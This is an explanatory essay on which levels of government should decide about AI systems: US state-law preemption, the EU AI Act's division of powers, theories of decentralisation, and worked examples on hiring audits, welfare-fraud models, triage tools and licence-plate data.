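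The concern about cost is reasonable. Suppose a company sells the same hiring tool in 20 cities, and each city requires a different kind of annual audit that costs $30,000. The company pays $600,000 a year, but would pay only $30,000 if all 20 cities accepted the same audit. However, cities could agree on a common audit method and keep the right to set stricter limits, so the saving does not necessarily require a ceiling on local rules.

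Opponents of preemption point out that Congress has passed little to replace the state laws it would override. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" and said the June draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum while the technology was changing fast. His group published a letter opposing any preemption, signed by more than 200 lawmakers of both parties in 42 states, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Civil rights groups objected that the draft did nothing about discrimination in jobs, housing or health care.

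Some of this criticism overstates the reach of the June draft, which exempted laws on the use of AI, including most rules against discrimination by employers and landlords. It applies better to the 2025 moratorium. The draft's critics have a stronger case about advanced models, because a state could not have responded to a new danger from them for three years.

Experience so far offers some support to both sides. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones close to industry practice had become law. If the laws that pass are this similar, the patchwork costs companies less than they fear. Illinois built on the laws in California and New York and added an independent audit, and the June draft also contained an audit requirement. That supports letting states experiment, but it also suggests that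 Congress now has enough examples to write a national rule.

The cost arguments give little reason to interfere with a city's own purchases, because a company does not have to redesign its product when San Diego stops buying it.

### The EU's division of powers

The EU's AI Act sets common rules for AI products so that a company can sell the same system in every member state. It applies directly, so national parliaments don't have to pass their own versions. According to its preamble, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises this. For most requirements on high-risk products, such as the design for human oversight in Article 14, member states therefore can't set weaker or stricter rules than the Act does.

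The Act leaves member states more choice where AI affects policing or work. Article 5 prohibits police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and particular victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes.

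Even these uses are unlawful unless the member state has passed a law permitting them. The state may permit all three, some, or none, and may add stricter conditions, but it may not drop the safeguards. These include prior approval of each use by a court or an independent authority. In an urgent case, police can start first but must request approval within 24 hours.

This arrangement leaves the choice to each member state. A mayor cannot permit live face recognition if the country has no law allowing it. If the country has such a law, the mayor's power to keep the technology out of the city's squares depends on who controls the police there, which varies by country.

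Employment is another exception. The Act lets member states keep or introduce laws that better protect workers when employers use AI, and allows collective agreements that do the same. It does not give cities a similar power over private employers.

European cities are largely free to choose their own software, because the Act sets conditions for using high-risk systems but does not oblige a public body to buy one. Amsterdam could abandon Smart Check without EU approval. A city can also require more than the Act does when it buys a system, but EU procurement law requires the city's conditions to relate to the purchase, be proportionate and treat bidders equally.

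### What a city can still refuse

In the United States, a city has a stronger right to refuse demands from the federal government than from its own state. The Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress may not order local officials to carry out a federal regulatory programme. A federal law that required city police to use face recognition would be open to the same objection. Congress can instead offer grants with conditions, and a city that depends on the money may find it hard to decline.

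A state can usually order local governments to use a technology. North Carolina's counties cannot opt out of the new state team that re-examines their child protection files, and a legislature could require counties to use a risk model in much the same way. If a state only permits a technology, cities can still decide whether to use it. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using face recognition without the legislature's authorisation. A 2022 law allowed it under conditions but did not require any police force to buy it.

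If a city refuses to use a system, others may still use it there. San Diego's vote on plate readers, for example, did not bind federal agencies or private camera owners.

Cities also face a limit when they use purchases to influence companies. In 1986 the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from firms that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because the state was punishing their conduct and not just choosing a supplier. In 1993 the court let a Massachusetts agency require a labour agreement on a harbour clean-up it was paying for. Both cases were about labour law, but they suggest that a city is legally safer if its conditions concern the product it is buying.

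### One city and two sets of hiring tools

Suppose an American city council is worried about software that ranks job applicants. State law requires employers only to tell applicants that they use AI. The council wants every employer in the city, including the city government, to get an independent bias audit each year and to have a person read each application before rejecting it.

The council first needs the power to regulate private employers. In a Dillon's Rule state, it would need a statute that grants this power. A home rule city is more likely to have it, though some states exclude relations between private parties from home rule.

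The council then has to determine whether the state's notice requirement is a minimum that local rules can exceed. The council can go ahead if the statute expressly permits stricter local rules, but not if it forbids them, as Texas does for local rules on the use of AI. If the statute is silent, a court may have to decide whether the legislature meant to allow stricter local rules. Statutes that aren't about AI can also limit what a city does. California's employment discrimination law reserves that field to the state, so a city ordinance there that banned biased hiring software would be open to challenge even if no AI law prevented it.

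Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers using certain automated hiring tools to have an independent bias audit from the previous year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants. The 2025 moratorium would probably have suspended this law. The June draft and the FRONTIER Act would not, because the law regulates employers that use the tools.

The invented city should therefore put its duties on employers as well. The exceptions in both bills cover an ordinance that bars employers from using unaudited tools. The June draft would have banned an ordinance requiring developers to retrain their models to remove bias. The FRONTIER Act would probably allow that ordinance, since bias in hiring is not a catastrophic risk, though it might still conflict with state law or face a constitutional challenge.

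The city doesn't need this power over other employers to set conditions on its own hiring. It can decline to buy the software, or require the audit in the contract and instruct its own staff to read every application. It must still follow state law on public contracts and civil service jobs. In a state like Texas, the conditions would be safer in the contract than in an ordinance, because the preemption clause names ordinances, resolutions and rules but not contracts. The city could ask a supplier to audit the version it sells to the city. But if the city refused to deal with any supplier that sold unaudited tools to anyone else, a court might see that as an attempt to regulate the whole market.

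If a city has 100,000 jobs and its council employs 3,000 people, the council's rules for itself cover 3 percent of the jobs. Applicants for the other 97,000 jobs have only the state's notice, unless the council also has the power to regulate private employers.

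## Which decisions about AI should be local and which central?

A city can have the legal power to refuse an AI system but be poorly equipped to judge it. Much of the case for local choice comes from economists and political theorists who argued about how to divide decisions between levels of government long before cities bought AI. They had factories, water supplies and police patrols in mind, so their arguments rest on conditions that software from a national company may not meet.

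### The man on the spot

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known argument from local knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an attack on central economic planning. A planner would need facts that no single person holds, such as which factory has an idle machine and which ship has room for cargo. These facts cannot reach a central office as statistics, because whoever compiles statistics has to lump together things that differ in important ways. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions that depend on such facts.

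A trained model predicts from this kind of lumped-together record, so the argument applies well to decisions about individual cases. Colorado's child-protection teams, for instance, knew about the new allegation, which the model did not take into account. But a council, like the model, lacks direct knowledge of the family. Hayek also conceded that well-chosen experts may be the best judges of scientific knowledge, and a model's error rate is closer to that kind of knowledge. A council is more likely to know whether the local records are accurate, whether the office has enough staff to check the output, and how residents get on with the police.

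In Hayek's account, people learn what they need to know about everyone else from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without knowing why. A council that buys licence-plate readers knows the price of the cameras, but that price doesn't reflect the burden they place on people who drive in from the next town.

### When is local choice more efficient?

Wallace Oates, an American economist, made the argument more exact in 1972. According to his decentralisation theorem, letting each place choose its own level of a public service is at least as good as imposing one level everywhere, provided that the service affects only the place that provides it and costs no less when a central government provides it. *The New Dynamics of Fiscal Federalism* (2025) adds that for local choice to be better, and not just as good, people must want different things and those who want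 the same thing must tend to live in the same place.

Places do seem to want different things from AI, as the votes on data centres suggest, but people are grouped into places by their views on AI only very roughly. New York's parents disagree with one another about AI in schools, and a citywide rule overrides the losing side just as a state rule would.

Software fails the condition about cost, because it is expensive to develop and cheap to supply to one more customer. But a hundred cities can buy the same license plate reader and each choose how long to keep the data. Economies of scale are a good reason to share the product and its testing, but a much weaker one to share the rules for using it.

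In *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, Oates (2002) doubts that a central government would write a different rule for each town, though in principle it could, because central officials don't know what each town wants and face political pressure to treat everyone alike. The case for local choice therefore depends on how governments behave, and it is weaker where a central agency consults towns and varies its rules.

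### Subsidiarity and self-government

The principle of subsidiarity puts the burden of proof on the higher level of government. The European Union's version, in *Title I Common Provisions* of the Treaty on European Union, lets the Union act outside its exclusive powers only if member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves, "either at central level or at regional and local level", and the Union can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the proposed action. This test restrains the Union, so it does not give Amsterdam a claim against the Dutch government.

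*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) draws on the philosopher Andreas Føllesdal to separate two ideas within subsidiarity. One is that the lowest level that can do a job effectively should do it. This weighs against local control when the job is testing an AI model and a small town can't do it. The other is that self-government is valuable to people even when someone else would govern more efficiently. A town can make that claim without a data scientist, but it needs a real choice about using AI, and a company that adds AI to software the town already uses may not offer one.

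### Many centres of authority

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied "polycentric" systems, in which many bodies decide independently but take account of one another. In the 1970s she and colleagues compared police forces across American metropolitan areas. They found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. Efficiency was higher where many forces handled direct services such as patrols, and also where only a few organisations ran support services such as radio and crime laboratories. Testing AI looks more like a support service than a direct one.

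The arrangement works only if communities can see how a supplier performs and can leave a bad one. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), based on interviews with staff in seven American local governments, gives reasons to doubt that they can. Suppliers often cited intellectual property when they refused to answer basic questions. One city struggling to reach its supplier discovered that the contract allowed five phone calls for support. Having many councils also provides less variety than it appears to if they all buy the same model, with the same flaws.

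### Two towns and one database

Suppose two towns of equal size share licence plate data. The first wants the police to keep it for 0 days and the second wants 30. A town's loss is the squared distance between a rule and its ideal, so a rule that is 10 days out is four times as bad as one that is 5 days out. A share *s* of each town's loss depends on the other's rule, because residents drive through both towns and the police search each other's records. For a town whose ideal is *a*, whose own rule is *r* and whose neighbour's rule is *q*, the loss is:

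(1 − *s*)(*r* − *a*)² + *s*(*q* − *a*)²

If each town sets its own rule, the first part of its loss is zero. Its neighbour's rule is 30 days from its ideal, so each town loses 900*s*, for a total of 1,800*s*. If the state imposes 15 days on both, each town loses 15² = 225 whatever *s* is, for a total of 450. Local choice is therefore better only if *s* is below 0.25. The size of the disagreement does not change this threshold, because if the second town wanted 60 days and the state again chose the midpoint, every loss would quadruple.

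The towns could also bargain. Their total loss is lowest if each moves a fraction *s* of the way towards the other's ideal, which brings it down to 1,800*s*(1 − *s*):

| *s* | Separate rules | Uniform 15 days | Best agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 180 | 450 | 162 (3 and 27 days) |
| 0.25 | 450 | 450 | 337.5 (7.5 and 22.5 days) |
| 0.5 | 900 | 450 | 450 (15 days each) |

At *s* = 0.25, where separate rules and a uniform rule are equally bad, an agreement is better than either. Two neighbouring towns could plausibly reach one, but the thousands of communities on a national camera network could not all negotiate with each other. A state could, however, write the agreement for its own towns.

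The threshold also depends on other assumptions. If a second rule costs the equivalent of 90 in extra training and audits, local choice is better only when *s* is below 0.2. If the second town's allies control the state legislature and impose 30 days on both towns, the uniform rule costs 900, and local choice is better up to *s* = 0.5. A supporter of central rules therefore also has to say what the centre would choose.

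The value of *s* is also partly a choice. A state law against searching other towns' records would make the first town less dependent on its neighbour's rule, but it would deprive the second town's police of evidence. Larger spillovers can even strengthen the case for local control. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007) shows that this can happen when towns left to themselves spend more on a public service than a central government would, because residents gain more from their neighbours' spending. Something similar could happen if cities tested AI systems thoroughly and published the results.

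The model's largest omission is rights. It gives each town a single ideal, so a resident of the second town who objects to being tracked for 30 days does not count. If that resident has a right not to be tracked without good reason, adding up the two towns' losses is the wrong way to decide.

### Who should test, and who has the experts?

The strongest argument for central standards is that each city doesn't need to repeat a good test. If a thorough test of a benefits model costs $200,000, 300 cities that each run one would spend $60 million. One central test and a $10,000 check in each city would cost $3.2 million. Several staff interviewed for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* wanted an outside body to certify systems for them. Suppliers reported results on their own private datasets, so cities could not compare products, and even staff who knew what to ask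 often could not tell whether the answer was good.

One objection to central testing is that a mistake can affect everyone. If a single central laboratory misses a particular defect 10 percent of the time, all 300 cities may buy the faulty system when it does. But central testing can use several laboratories. Five weaker laboratories that each miss the defect 40 percent of the time would all miss it only about 1 percent of the time, if they worked independently and published their findings. Real laboratories would share some methods and blind spots, so they would all miss it more often than that, and five would raise more false alarms and cost more than one.

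Small places also lack specialists. *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of the British public sector, cites a government review that found 2 percent of local public sector staff had a background in digital technology or data, compared with 6 percent across the whole public sector. Two interviewees said that 95 percent of local staff were using AI, without formal training. National guidance existed, but staff found it hard to understand and apply.

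Councillors who are not engineers can decide about bridges and water treatment because they can hire or borrow one. Similarly, a state could pay for AI specialists who advise small towns and leave the decisions to the towns. Expertise is also of little use without authority over the purchase. In one American city, a supplier told the IT director that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. City policy required her department's approval, so she refused the purchase. In other cities, the staff who reviewed AI had no power over the final decision, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had not met the city's standards.

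### Which level is easier to capture?

A police department can dominate a small council that gets most of its information about surveillance from the police, and officials may know only what a salesperson has shown them about a product. The fear that local government is especially vulnerable to powerful interests goes back to the *Federalist Papers* of 1787, in which James Madison defended a large republic partly on this ground. *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (Bardhan and Mookherjee, 2000) examines this fear with a model in which two parties compete for votes, a lobby of rich citizens pays for their campaigns, and campaign spending sways only uninformed voters.

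In Bardhan and Mookherjee's model, whether local or national government is easier to capture depends on the circumstances. Local government is easier to capture if voters know less about local politics, or if the rich find it harder to organise nationally. It can be harder to capture if local elections are less predictable, because the lobby then has less reason to back the favourite. Money can also win more votes nationally, since a party can move it to the districts where it has the most effect. In that case national government ends up more captured than the most equal districts but less captured than the most unequal ones. There was little evidence to test the model. Bardhan and Mookherjee cite a study of a schooling programme in Bangladesh, which found that aid was less badly targeted at the local level.

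The model concerns rich voters and campaign money, so it applies only loosely to AI companies. A large supplier is already organised nationally, which removes one of the reasons for trusting the centre more. It would have to win over hundreds of councils to get weak rules everywhere, but only one legislature if that legislature can overrule them. But a council's decision to accept a free trial may get no press coverage. To guard against supplier influence, a council needs independent advice and public contracts, while a central testing body needs funding that does not come from the companies it tests.

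### Rights that do not depend on an address

The simplest argument for central minimum rights is that people refused a benefit have the same interest in knowing why wherever they live. This argument does not depend on spillovers. Another is that local majorities can treat minorities badly. Bardhan and Mookherjee note that distrust of local government was common in American arguments for federal intervention during the civil rights era.

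The best reply is that central majorities can be unjust too, and that a central rule can remove protections as well as guarantee them. Making the central rule a minimum answers much of this, since cities can still add protections, but it leaves open which protections are basic enough to include. Notice that an AI system is being used, reasons for its decisions, correction of wrong data, and an appeal to someone who can change the result are good candidates, because people need them to contest any decision, whatever local opinion of AI is. Freedom from face recognition in the street is more disputed.

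The same legal right can protect people less in some towns than in others. An appeal does little good in a town where one official has 400 of them to hear, so a central government that sets a minimum standard may also have to pay for towns to meet it.

Some people also fear a "race to the bottom", in which places weaken their rules to attract companies. Oates thinks the evidence for this is poor. When the Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities to the states in the 1980s, the few studies of the period found that neither spending on pollution control nor environmental quality fell. This is mildly reassuring, but it concerns states and pollution, and a town with few other sources of tax revenue may be much more willing to bargain.

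### A possible division of labour

These arguments suggest dividing the decisions among three levels. Central bodies would test systems and set minimum rights. Communities would decide whether to use a system and for what. Front-line staff would judge individual cases, with the time, information and authority to depart from the system's output.

Others have proposed similar arrangements. *The urban right to AI* (2026) combines central minimum protections with local institutions that authorise and contest systems in public space. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) separates matters that need coordination, such as basic rights and extreme risks, from those that benefit from experiment. These arrangements are attractive because they give each decision to people who are likely to know something relevant, but it is unclear whether they would work for a particular AI system.

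### A model for detecting welfare fraud

Take a model that selects benefit claims for investigation. A central laboratory finds that it catches 60 percent of claims with serious errors and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. Two cities consider buying it. In one, 20 percent of claims have serious errors, and in the other 5 percent do. For every 1,000 claims, the results are:

| | City with 20% errors | City with 5% errors |
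|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 120 | 30 |
| People wrongly flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 24% |

The test was accurate for both cities, but the second city would investigate about three innocent people for each error it found. This supports the proposed division, because the city has to decide whether that is worthwhile and needs its own figures to do so. Caseworkers would then review each flagged claim, preferably with documents the model has not seen.

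This division does not work for fairness. Amsterdam's model disadvantaged different groups on different measures, so someone had to choose which measure mattered. If the central laboratory chooses, it presents a political decision as testing. It could instead publish all the measures and let each city choose, but then a claimant's protection against discrimination would depend on where they live. A reasonable compromise is for national law to set limits on all the main measures that every city must meet, as long as the limits are loose enough for a model to meet them all.

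The way governments split costs and savings can also distort the local decision. Suppose the model costs a city €300,000 a year and prevents €1 million in wrong payments, but the national government funds 80 percent of benefits. The city's share of the savings is only €200,000, so it refuses a system that would save the public €700,000 overall. If instead the city kept all the recovered money and the national government paid for the software, the city would have a reason to investigate too many people. A government that funds the benefits will therefore want a say in how officials check them.

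A local vote can also leave the people affected without control. Benefit recipients, for example, are usually a minority of voters, and their neighbours may support profiling them.

### A tool for hospital triage

An emergency department could use AI to rank patients by how urgently they need care. The case for central testing is stronger here than for the welfare model, because the signs of a heart attack do not depend on local opinion. Hospitals would still need to check the tool on their own patients, who may be older or arrive later than those in the test.

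The local decision is harder to defend. Suppose good trials show that the tool reduces missed emergencies from 10 to 6 in every 10,000 patients. A town that voted against it would accept four avoidable misses per 10,000 patients, some among visitors who had no vote. An unconscious patient cannot choose another hospital. With evidence that strong, a national health service could reasonably require the tool, or at least make hospitals justify refusing it. If the evidence were weak, letting hospitals choose would be safer than imposing the tool on all of them at once.

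Even when a central body requires an AI tool, local staff still have choices to make about its use. A threshold that sends 12 patients an hour for immediate treatment does not work in a department that can treat only six. Clinicians who know the department's staffing should set the threshold, and a council vote on it would add little. The clinicians should publish the results so that the public can see who waits longer.

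Nurses are well placed to judge cases, because they can see that a patient is grey and sweating when the record says "mild chest pain". But they may have only a minute to do it, and the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions were also looking at the evidence. If the department is too busy for nurses to form their own view, giving them the final decision transfers responsibility to them without adding much protection for patients.

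### A shared camera network

Plate readers are easy to test centrally. A laboratory can measure how often they misread a plate in rain or darkness, and national law can require an officer to confirm the plate before stopping a car. The other two parts of the division work badly because the data leave the town that approved the cameras.

A town does not control its neighbours' cameras, and San Diego discovered that it did not control every search of its own data either. The officer who runs a search makes the front-line judgement, and that officer may work for a force 200 miles away and answer to a different council.

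A state or regional body therefore has to decide who may search across boundaries, for which crimes, and who checks the logs. Towns could still decide whether to install cameras. The state could also require outside police forces to follow the rules of the town whose data they search. Each town would then keep control of its own records, but its residents' cars would still be subject to a neighbouring town's rules when driven there. Deleting readings according to where the car's owner lives would fix this, but thieves could then steal cars from the town with the shortest retention period.

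### Software that arrives without a decision

All of this assumes that somebody decides to deploy a system. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* found that most AI reached the local governments it studied by other routes. Staff used free services or bought subscriptions on a city payment card that were too cheap to require formal review. Departments accepted donations or reused another government's contract. Suppliers added AI to products that cities already had, and some refused to let cities opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker, but others could not switch off AI features in software they depended on.

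A tool's price is a poor guide to its risk. A free transcription tool can send a confidential interview to its maker, while an expensive traffic model may affect nobody's rights. One city in the interviews centrally reviewed everything involving an outside company, including gifts. This helps catch risky free tools, but it delays harmless purchases and cannot force a supplier to provide an off switch.

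If national law required suppliers to announce new AI features and leave them off until the customer turned them on, even a town with two IT staff could decide whether to use them. Some of the interviewed staff thought that basic transparency, such as saying how a company would use residents' data, should be a condition of selling at all. They were tired of negotiating for it one contract at a time.
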